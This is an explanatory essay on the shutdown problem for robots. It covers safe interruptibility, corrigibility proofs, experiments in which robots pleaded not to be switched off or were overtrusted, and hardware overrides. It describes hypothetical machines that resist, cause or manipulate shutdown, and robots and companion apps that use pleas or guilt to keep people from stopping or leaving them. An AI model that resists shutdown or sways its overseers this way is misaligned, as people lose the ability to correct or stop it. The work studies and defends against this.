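In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Fetching a box therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to fetch boxes. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data may introduce another bias.

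Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in the world, like rain. The robot's actual behaviour becomes a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}} = \theta_t I\,\pi_{\text{stop}} + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi$$

*π* is the robot's own policy, and *π*_stop is the behaviour an interruption forces on it, such as halting. *I* is the strength of the interruption signal, from 0 to 1, and *θ_t* limits the probability that the signal takes effect at time *t*. A robot is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions.

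Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value *Q* of each action by adding the immediate reward *r* to the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor *γ*:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

To value an action, Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation *s*′, even if the robot doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes. Once the warehouse robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced halt is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying was possible even when someone forced a halt. Sarsa averages the two outcomes to get 0.5, so a robot using Sarsa stays indoors.

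Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. They made Sarsa safely interruptible by having it learn from the action its own policy would have chosen rather than the action it was forced to take. They left open whether a similar change would work for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient, one such family, among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification. This matters because engineers commonly train walking robots with policy-gradient methods.

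The proof for Q-learning also requires that the world have a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and that the robot try every action in every situation infinitely often. To make this possible, *θ_t* has to start below 1 and rise towards it, so the robot sometimes ignores an interruption. Otherwise, a robot that people always stopped at the same doorway would never find out what lay beyond it. In one permitted schedule, *θ_t* is 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the robot may still ignore about 7% of full-strength interruptions after a million steps. An emergency stop has to work every time, so this learning is better done in simulation or with milder interruptions.

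Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve when several robots learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that are sufficient for it when the robots learn about one another's actions, but not when each learns independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

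### Corrigibility and the failure of indifference

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what a robot learns. Corrigibility is a broader property. A corrigible AI system does not resist when its authorised overseers correct it, change it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues also wanted such a system to avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, and to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it. They reduced the problem to a machine with one button and set five conditions for its goal:

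1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other machines, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of adding penalties for tampering with the button. A machine with a reason to tamper would search for methods the penalties did not cover, and they thought nobody should build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search seemed likely to fail. They compared the penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster to counteract a heater that burns the bread.

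Another simple approach is to give the machine a fixed reward for shutting down. If the reward is too low, the machine gains by preventing the shutdown. If the reward is too high, the machine gains by getting someone to shut it down, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Utility indifference, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts. If *U_N* is the normal goal and *U_S* the goal of shutting down, the machine receives *U_N* when nobody presses the button and *U_S* + *f* when someone does, where

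$$f = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

Both expectations depend on the machine's earlier action. If the machine expects 8 points from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, *f* is 8. If the first figure rises to 12, so does *f*. The machine therefore has no reason to give up any points to change the chance that someone presses the button, and it shuts down when someone does.

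Soares and colleagues showed that this still fails in two ways. Suppose the machine writes control software for heavy construction equipment, and making that equipment obey the shutdown button would take slightly more effort. The machine has no reason to make that effort, because its compensation rises to cover whatever it would lose in a shutdown, however badly that shutdown goes. Leaving the equipment unable to obey the button violates the fourth condition.

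The other failure involves a coin toss worth 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. A machine that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would stay unpressed only after heads, so the average without a press would be 10. The compensation makes the shutdown cases worth 10 as well, so the machine expects 10 overall and builds the arm. A machine without access to its own button could get the same benefit by committing to do damage after tails, so that its programmers would press the button.

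Even if a robot has a perfect incentive to shut down, someone still has to define what "shut down" means. Soares and colleagues asked whether a machine in the middle of construction should immediately give up control of its heavy equipment, which could endanger people nearby. Cutting power to a walking humanoid raises the same problem, because the robot may fall.

### Thornley's theorems

Utility indifference is only one way to specify a goal, so its failure doesn't show that the problem is hard in general. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a much wider class of agents. He assumed, among other things, that an agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans at least one step ahead, and that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.

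One theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. An agent that doesn't mind tampering in itself will try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, because this makes that outcome more likely, and will try to cause the press if it prefers shutdown.

Thornley also showed that a useful agent will rarely lack a preference about being switched off, which limits the obvious solution of building an agent with no such preference. He imagined an agent that discovers facts and, between two runs of the same length, always prefers the one with more facts. If each run yields zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. For example, if it had no preference between three facts in a short run and four in a long one, it would have to prefer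 four facts in a short run to four in a long one.

The remaining theorem shows that, under Thornley's assumptions, more patient agents will sacrifice more to control the shutdown button, though planning ahead is also much of what makes an agent useful. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101.

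Designers could try to train an agent to be averse to tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that the training had worked. An agent that leaves the button alone may have learned a general rule against blocking it, or may have learned only to avoid the specific methods its trainers penalised. Misleading arguments, threats and decoy buttons would each need separate training. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it sees an unusually large gain from tampering.

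Thorstad argues that the theorems leave out what happens once someone asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent may also comply, because the request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, or because it cares about people's preferences and values complying for its own sake. Getting from the theorems to a catastrophe requires further assumptions about how little the agent cares, which Thorstad says nobody has adequately defended.

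He is right about what the theorems prove, but his reply works less well for a robot that acts before anyone asks. The care robot against the wall has received no request to consider, and its position makes any request less likely to succeed. Carey's faulty robot, by contrast, received the command but misunderstood what was at stake.

### Neutrality about when a run ends

Thornley's own proposal is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer five deliveries in an hour to four, and nine in two hours to eight, but would have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between five deliveries in one hour and nine in two would prefer six in one hour to nine in two, whereas Thornley's agent would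 still have no preference. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, this and some further conditions together imply that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between longer and shorter runs.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds. Their reward function gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length, so it learns to choose between lengths at random while still doing well within each one. Later work extended the method to larger networks and four language models. In an October 2026 update to the *Towards Shutdownable Agents* post, the researchers reported that the order of the options partly caused some earlier language-model results, so they repeated the tests with the order randomised. In the updated results, the trained models show both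 behaviours in unfamiliar settings. The game-playing agents also score 11% or 17% higher for usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm.

That usefulness score compares an agent's performance only with the best possible in a run of the same length. Thorstad objects that this hides a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 100. A neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 50.5, yet receives a perfect usefulness score. The researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. If a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral robot has no reason to make even a short detour to its charger.

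### Other proposals from 2024 to 2026

Some researchers propose making shutdown the AI's goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, argue that such a system could be safe, and that designers can overcome the objection that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes placing the shutdown button between two barriers, so that an AI able to break through the inner one presses the button before it can break through the outer one. The proposed proof needs strong assumptions. Before the AI gains any dangerous set of abilities, it must have a lesser set that is enough to break the inner barrier. Its abilities must not jump suddenly, and it must pursue the goal its designers intended. The designers must also heed the warning when the AI shuts itself down.

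*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting any goal into one that makes an agent accept changes and shutdown. The method meets four of Soares and colleagues' five conditions, and an extension covers machines that the agent builds. Unlike the off-switch game, it doesn't require the agent to care about what people want. But a robot with a bad goal would still do harm until somebody stopped it. The paper also cites further conditions from Carey and Everitt (2023), including that the system keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when they would benefit from it. The care robot that calls a bruising grip normal fails this condition even if it stops as soon as someone presses its button.

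*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a small set of values that meets all five conditions, even if the agent sees only part of its surroundings and makes copies of itself. It also proves that being corrigible and doing good overall are logically independent. The design achieves both only if people are at least mildly vigilant.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the off-switch game's uncertainty with preference gaps like Thornley's. It adds non-Archimedean utilities, which let some values outweigh any quantity of lesser goods. With ordinary utilities, if obeying a stop command is worth 1,000 points and a task is worth 1, then 1,001 tasks justify disobedience. The paper's non-Archimedean utilities rank obedience above any number of tasks.

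### What hardware guarantees and what depends on training

These proofs assume that a robot has a certain goal or learns in a certain way, but they don't show that training will produce that goal. Engineers, by contrast, can test an emergency stop circuit without knowing anything about the robot's goals.

| Guarantee | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button cuts power to the motors | Contacts, relay and drives | Parts wear out, or the robot falls |
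| The robot stays stopped until someone resets it | Latching button and reset circuit | Someone resets it too soon |
| Interruptions don't bias what it learns | Learning algorithm and training conditions | The real world breaks the proof's assumptions |
| Other machines it controls also stop | A shared stop circuit, or else training | The robot adds a machine outside the circuit |
| The robot doesn't keep people from the button | Training, unless the button is out of its reach | Its goal is wrong, or it is too sure of itself |
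| It doesn't talk people out of pressing | Training and limits on what it may say | It learns that reassurance prevents stops |

Designers can move some of these guarantees from training to hardware. A second stop button by the door makes it pointless for the care robot to park against the wall to block the first, and a stop pendant in a carer's pocket works from the next room. Neither helps if the person with the control no longer wants to use it.

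The off-switch game doesn't rule this out, because it treats the person's judgement as fixed. Suppose the robot's reassurances have left the man willing to allow anything. Deferring to him now yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting without asking. The robot has no incentive to disable the switch and may still wait for his answer every time, but his judgement no longer adds the 4 points it used to.

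## How strongly do robots sway people, and can they sway them out of using the off switch?

Two experiments that come fairly close to the care robot's case tested whether real robots can talk people out of using an off switch. In both, people could switch off a robot that pleaded to stay on. Most switched it off, but many hesitated, and in one experiment three in ten left the robot running.

### Robots that pleaded to stay on

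*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A researcher secretly controlled the robot from another room. Then a voice from a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked, which nobody had mentioned before. The robot responded to 43 of them with "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared, but stayed silent with the other 42.

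Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. The difference is 28 percentage points, but the groups were small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 42 points. The other 30 people who heard the plea tried to switch the robot off, but they waited an average of 10.0 s first, compared with 4.7 s when the robot was silent. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel another 8 m during the extra delay. These averages leave out everyone who never tried, so they understate how much the plea held people back.

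Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's manner. For some people it told jokes and looked forward to its birthday, and for others it stuck to the task. The average delays were:

| Robot's manner | Robot pleaded | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Businesslike | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

The researchers had expected people to find the chatty robot harder to switch off. The robot's manner made no detectable difference to how many people left it on, but people hesitated longest with the businesslike robot, perhaps because its sudden fear was so out of character. The standard deviation in that group was 15.4 s, larger than the average delay, so a few very slow people may account for much of the result.

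The main weakness of this result as evidence about safety is that leaving Nao on did no harm. Some participants said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to go against its will. Others wrote that they had been given a choice, were curious whether it would keep talking, or were afraid of doing something wrong. A man with bruises on his arms has a reason to press the button that these students lacked, so 30% probably overestimates how many people would leave on a robot that is plainly hurting someone. The figure may be a better guide to cases where the danger is uncertain, as when the bruises might have another cause.

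In the earlier experiment, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants had less choice. They played a code-breaking game for eight minutes alongside the iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face. Their written instructions said they would then have to switch it off with a dial, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged every participant to leave it on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

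All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 s on average if it had been polite and played well, and 11.8 s if it had been pushy and played badly. The slowest group had only eight members, and Bartneck and colleagues asked readers to treat the results with great care. Because every robot begged, the experiment can't show what effect the begging had. The 34.5 s isn't comparable with the 10.0 s that Horstmann and colleagues measured, because it was timed from the order until the dial reached "off" and so includes the time people spent listening.

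Nobody refused to switch the robot off in 2007, while almost a third of those who heard its plea in 2018 left it on. The experiments differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that the 2007 participants were told to switch the robot off, while those in 2018 were only given the option. Horstmann and colleagues describe other experiments consistent with this explanation. In one, every participant followed instructions to give a robot what looked like the strongest available electric shock, and in another, everyone smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to. People seem to readily follow a clear instruction from another person despite a robot's plea, but the man in the chair is alone, with nobody to instruct him.

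A robot's appearance may matter less than what it says. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had either a small humanoid robot or a non-humanoid one protest aloud against a command. In their initial results, whether the robot was humanoid made no significant difference to what people did.

### Too much confidence in the machine

A robot's plea to be left on works on someone who is already thinking of pressing the off switch, but a person who believes that the robot knows best may never consider pressing it.

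Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested this with a staged fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it performed badly on the way, going into the wrong room and circling twice, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Once the volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door the volunteer had come in by.

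All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it fail. That is striking, but 13 is a small sample. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. The experiment also compared only a reliable robot with an unreliable one, with no group that had no robot. Some people might have tried the back exit anyway, because there was smoke in the corridor they had come along.

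Smaller trials brought the total to 42 volunteers. In some trials, an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down, and people still followed it. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

People in the same team's earlier simulations had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase trust, partly because following the robot lets people hand over responsibility for the decision. If so, a manufacturer that tests its robot on calm people at a computer will underestimate how readily frightened people will follow it. Overconfidence in robots can also lead people to do nothing. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that evacuees may wait for a robot before they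 leave.

The care robot's remark that the pressure is normal relies on this kind of confidence. The man doesn't have to like the robot to believe it, and he may have good reason to if its readings have been right all year.

### Obeying a robot without believing it

People sometimes obey a robot even when they think it is wrong. In *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), a human or robot experimenter told participants to rename computer files and pressed them to continue when they wanted to quit. With the robot, a small, childlike humanoid, 46% of participants continued for 80 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. With the human, 86% did, according to Vice's *a robot made me do it*.

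In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), the researchers described how participants argued with the robot, reasoning with it and proposing compromises. Some said afterwards that they had carried on even though they thought it might be broken. All of them knew they could leave at any time, and many raised this with the robot before going back to the files.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this work to a remote-controlled robot and to robots with different bodies. About half of participants continued the tedious task under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The team found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggested that its perceived authority may matter more.

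These experiments compare a robot with other sources of authority. They don't include people who worked without being urged on, so they can't show how many would have finished anyway, out of politeness or because they had signed up for it. The robot also had a university's backing. Renaming files is boring but not dangerous, so obeying a robot in that setting is weak evidence that someone would let it injure them.

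*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* found a similar gap between robots and people. A coach, which was either a person, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, urged participants to keep practising a visual search task after they asked to stop. People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, but less than with the human. A second study added Baxter, an industrial robot, and got the same results from people used to a strict chain of command.

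Giving a robot a higher rank can backfire. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which the humanoid Pepper either ran the session alone or was introduced by a human experimenter as a helper. People were more likely to comply when Pepper was the helper, according to the literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025). The same review cites a study with the opposite result, in which people working with a human and a robot followed whichever had authority. A care robot may have more influence when it invokes a person's authority, as in "the doctor wants you to continue," than when it claims its own.

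### Group pressure and encouragement

Social pressure, unlike authority, involves no orders. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated this with three small humanoid robots in place of the actors. Sixty adults took part: 20 did the task alone, 20 with three other people and 20 with the three robots. On the 12 of 18 rounds in which the others gave a wrong answer, the people made adults significantly less accurate, but the robots did not.

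The 43 children, aged seven to nine, did worse on those rounds with the robots than children who worked alone. Of their wrong answers, 74% matched the robots' answer, whereas random choices between the two wrong lines would have matched about half the time. The children did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

The experiment didn't test children alongside other children, so it can't show whether robots exert more or less pressure on them than classmates do. Vollmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the adult who brought the robots. Adults who ignored three small robots might respond differently to adult-sized ones.

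Adults resist robots mainly when the pressure is to fit in. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a September 2026 study of students given a wrong mathematics answer by a robot, reviews work that separates this pressure from the influence of information. When people are unsure of the answer, they take guidance from computers, robots and humans to a similar degree. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, from March 2026, draws the same distinction and adds that hard tasks and time pressure strengthen the effect. Judging whether a grip is too tight is much harder than comparing two lines, so Asch's task probably makes adults look more resistant than they would be with a care robot.

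A single robot can also shift adults' choices by encouraging them. In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues), 180 psychology students inflated 30 balloons on a screen, earning a penny for each pump but losing a balloon's earnings if it burst. A third played alone, a third played beside a Pepper robot that only gave instructions, and a third played beside one that also made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

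The median number of pumps among students with the encouraging robot was 1.23 times that of students playing alone and 1.22 times that of students beside the quiet robot, so the robot's mere presence had almost no effect. The paper's statistical test treats every pump as a separate event, although each student made hundreds, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is. Most of the students were women, and the participants risked losing only pennies.

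The encouragement was also good advice. A balloon could burst at any of 128 pumps with equal probability, so someone who plans to stop after *n* pumps can expect to earn

$$\frac{n(128-n)}{128} \text{ pence}$$

Average earnings per balloon are highest when people stop at 64 pumps. Stopping at 30 earns 23p on average, and stopping at 50 about 30p. The robot spoke when people stopped before 50 or when a balloon burst, and the students it encouraged earned 20% more than those who played alone. The experiment shows that a robot can change how much risk people take, but not that it can persuade them to take risks that lower their expected earnings.

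After a balloon burst, people playing alone cut their next attempt to a median of 0.81 times the previous one. People with the encouraging robot didn't cut back. Hanoch and colleagues think the encouragement may have overridden what people learned from the bad outcome. But people with the quiet robot didn't cut back significantly either, so the encouragement may not be the whole cause.

### Attachment

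Horstmann and colleagues' participants spent ten minutes talking with a Nao robot, which is too short for attachment to form, so the result doesn't rule out that a bond built over a year could have an effect. Participants who liked the robot more reported more stress after choosing whether to switch it off, which suggests how a bond could make the decision harder.

People can like a machine without following its advice. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments with software agents, not robots. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw the agent's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answer. In another experiment, on moral decisions, people preferred a humanlike voice but listened more to a robotic one. The researcher attributes this to automation bias, the tendency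 to see machines as more objective than people. If the same is true of robots, a charming care robot might be less convincing about grip pressure than a blunt one, but people might find it harder to switch off.

The most direct evidence on emotional appeals made as a user leaves also comes from chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such responses increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

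The 14-fold figure sounds very large partly because people normally send few messages after saying goodbye. Sending another message is also a much smaller concession than leaving a faulty machine running. Still, the result suggests that an appeal can delay people who resent it, and a robot stays on while its user argues with it instead of pressing the off switch.

Evidence on long-term use of robots is thin. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites a longer study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions. That growing trust may be reasonable, and the study didn't measure whether people would overlook a fault. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (2022) pointed to the need for more long-term studies. None of these experiments tested anything close to a year of daily lifts in which the man depends on the robot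 to get out of his chair.

### Does a physical body add influence?

The evidence is mixed on whether a robot that can stand beside someone, look at them and touch them sways people more than a face on a screen. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), is a meta-analysis of 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with a similar one on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, how present it felt or how engaged people were. Only 10 to 12 studies supplied usable figures for each outcome, the results varied widely, and the analysis didn't cover persuasion.

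Esterwood and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots had an advantage on objective measures but not on people's own ratings. This could explain some of the disagreement, and it matters for an off switch because pressing one is behaviour. Some studies that Andriella and colleagues review fit this pattern. People in healthcare settings followed instructions from a robot more than from a tablet. In another study, people gave a robot and a smart speaker similar trust ratings but were more willing to keep using the robot after it failed.

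Other experiments found little effect. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* compared coaches in the room with coaches on live video and found that the difference had only a weak effect on compliance. Xu (2023) pooled experiments on robots' social cues and found small overall effects on trust and on the feeling that the robot was socially present, with larger effects for faces and movement.

A robot's body probably adds to its influence, but what the robot says seems to matter more. In the balloon experiment, Pepper raised the number of pumps by about a fifth when it encouraged people and by about 1% when it didn't. Nao's body was the same whether it pleaded or stayed silent, but 30% of people left it on when it pleaded, compared with 2% when it stayed silent.

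### Robots driven by language models

Pepper and Nao recited lines that researchers had written in advance. A robot with a language model can respond to someone's specific reason for wanting to stop it, so the older results are a poor guide to how persuasive such robots could become.

In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a robot used a language model to try to change people's decisions, and people complied in 22 of 36 attempts. With so few attempts, the underlying rate could be from about 45% to 75%. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) had 63 people play a 12-round game with a model-driven robot that was either agreeable or not. This comparison can isolate the effect of personality, but it can't measure how much a talking robot sways people compared with a silent one, because both groups had a talking robot.

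There is much more evidence on language models without bodies. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025) combined studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that the models can match human persuaders, depending on the model, the design of the conversation and the subject. In the file-renaming experiment, the robot's fixed prompts were about half as effective as a human supervisor. If a language model closed that gap, the robot's 46% could rise towards the supervisor's 86%. This is not a forecast, since persuading someone in text differs from supervising them in person, but results from scripted robots may be too reassuring.

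### Effect sizes outside the laboratory

Most of these figures come from studies in which a young adult met an unfamiliar robot once. Parts of that set-up exaggerate the robot's influence, because participants lost nothing by leaving Nao on, the robots were a novelty, and participants could assume that the researchers wouldn't let anything bad happen. Other parts understate it, because participants didn't need the robot, hadn't lived with it and could go home afterwards. The man in the chair, by contrast, would lose his help in standing up if he pressed the button. No experiment described here shows which effect is stronger.

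The meta-analyses don't answer the question either, because they pool measures of trust, presence and engagement, not whether people comply with a robot. The available evidence supports a few rough conclusions. A robot's direct request or encouragement can change the choices of a noticeable minority of people, usually fewer than a human would sway. Its silent presence has little effect. Children are more susceptible to group pressure from robots than adults are, and people who are unsure or frightened may follow a robot that has already failed.

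Some people are also more at risk than an average suggests. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, the plea significantly delayed people who were enthusiastic about technology or had few negative feelings about robots, but had no significant effect on the timing of people with strongly negative attitudes. The people most likely to buy a home robot may therefore be those its pleas delay most, and a safety test on sceptical volunteers would miss them.

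Even a small effect is large by the standards of safety engineering. If a plea in a real home had only a quarter of its laboratory effect, or 7 percentage points, it would prevent 70 stops out of every 1,000 occasions when somebody ought to stop the robot, a failure rate no engineer would accept in a button.

### Overrides that don't depend on the user's willingness

The most reliable protection is one that doesn't depend on a person's decision, such as a hard limit on grip force enforced outside the planning software. This limit prevents the bruises whether or not the man believes the robot's explanation. It isn't an override and can't cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but it removes the easiest opportunity for a persuasive robot to do harm.

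For other dangers, designers can reverse the default so that the robot needs permission to continue. A care robot could lift the man only while he holds an enabling switch, like the one on an industrial pendant, and lower him gently if he lets go. To continue against his wishes, the robot would have to persuade him to keep holding the switch, whereas Nao only had to persuade people to do nothing. This wouldn't work for someone with weak hands, and a man who fully trusts the robot won't let go.

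A timer avoids some of these problems. It could shut the robot down every night, once the robot was in a safe state, and keep it off until someone restarted it. If the man had doubts about the robot, he would only have to leave it off. Daily shutdowns would also make switching the robot off routine. The timer has to be separate from the software that plans the robot's speech and movements, or the robot could learn to postpone the shutdown.

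Giving a second person a stop control helps only if that person finds out that something is wrong. The robot should send its grip readings straight to a carer's phone as raw numbers, because a carer who reads only a summary by the language model that talks to the man could be as misled as he is. The carer could then stop the robot remotely or phone the man and tell him to switch it off. Bartneck and colleagues' result suggests that a plain instruction from a person may be enough to overcome the robot's pleading. The carer should have no daily contact with the robot, and somebody else has to be on call when the carer is asleep.

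Some measures still rely on the user but make it harder for the robot to interfere. A simple sensor beside the stop button could mute the loudspeaker whenever a hand came near, without involving the planning software. In the 2018 experiment, the robot made its plea in the few seconds between people hearing that they could switch it off and acting on that option, which is when a mute would help. The robot might still need to warn the man that he will fall if it lets go. Designers could store that warning as a fixed recording that plays only when it is true, so the robot can't make up its own.

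The button should also work on the first press, because each failed attempt gives a robot more time to talk and a hesitant person another chance to give up. Nao shut down only if people held down its button, and a short press produced a status report. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help from the experimenter.

Manufacturers could test this in homes where people have lived with a robot for months. They would simulate a harmless fault, let the robot speak as usual in some homes and mute it in others, and record how many people stopped the robot and how long they took. The results should include people who never press the button, because an average delay based only on those who do will make the override look safer than it is.

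## When is a robot's influence acceptable?

Muting a robot while someone reaches for its stop button is easy to justify, but its influence at other times is harder to judge. When the care robot reminds the man to take his tablets, it is trying to change what he does, and he would be worse off if it never succeeded.

People who want robots to have minimal influence could mean any of three rules:

- The robot has no influence at all on what people believe, want or choose.
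- The robot has no more influence than its task needs.
- The robot has no influence that the person would reject on reflection, meaning if they understood how it worked and had time to think it over.

### Three rules and four robots

The rules give different answers for a medication reminder, a coach for stroke patients, a robot that serves customers in a shop and a companion for a lonely person:

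| Robot | No influence | No more than the task needs | Nothing the person would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication reminder | Forbids reminders | Allows a reminder, but not guilt | Allows nagging if the person wants it |
| Rehabilitation coach | Forbids encouragement | Allows false praise if nothing else works | Forbids false praise for most patients |
| Shopping robot | Forbids even answering questions | Depends on whether the task is to help or to sell | Forbids invented shortages |
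| Companion | Forbids comforting anyone | Allows almost anything that deepens the bond | Forbids guilt at goodbyes, unless the bond has changed the person's judgement |

A ban on all influence is too strict for any of these robots, because even telling a customer a price changes what she believes.

The task rule is more useful, but it depends on who defines the task. If the shopping robot's task is to help a customer find batteries, it can tell her the shelf and the size, and it doesn't need to hint that the batteries are about to sell out. If its task is to sell batteries, it may need to give that hint. So the rule limits a robot's influence only if the task is what the user wants done.

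The reflection rule resembles some philosophical theories of autonomy. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) summarises one by John Christman, in which people act autonomously if they act on values they wouldn't revise after learning what had influenced them. This helps explain what is wrong with false praise. A patient who learned that her coach had praised every exercise, good or bad, would probably feel cheated, even if the praise had got her walking sooner.

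However, a robot's influence can change the judgement that is meant to test it. Critics of theories like Christman's use the example of a 1950s housewife who sincerely believes, after a lifetime of social pressure, she should obey her husband. A man whose companion robot has gradually replaced his friends may approve of the robot just as sincerely.

The two weaker rules work better together. False praise can pass the task rule but fails the reflection rule. A customer who doesn't mind advertisements might, on reflection, accept a robot that slips them into conversation, but this fails the task rule because the robot can help the customer find batteries without them. A robot's influence is therefore acceptable if it serves a task the user has chosen, goes no further than that task needs, and would still be welcome if the user knew how it worked.

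### The objection that influence is unavoidable

A robot can't avoid influencing people. If it doesn't remind a man to take his tablets, he may forget them. If it reminds him at eight rather than nine, he takes them before breakfast instead of after. Formosa points out that what a robot leaves out, and the order in which it presents the rest, can also affect choices without anyone noticing.

Borenstein and Arkin's *Robotic Nudges* repeats an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of the nudge. Many cash machines return the customer's card before dispensing the money, so fewer people forget their card. The machine has to return the card either before or after the cash, and either order affects how many people leave the card behind.

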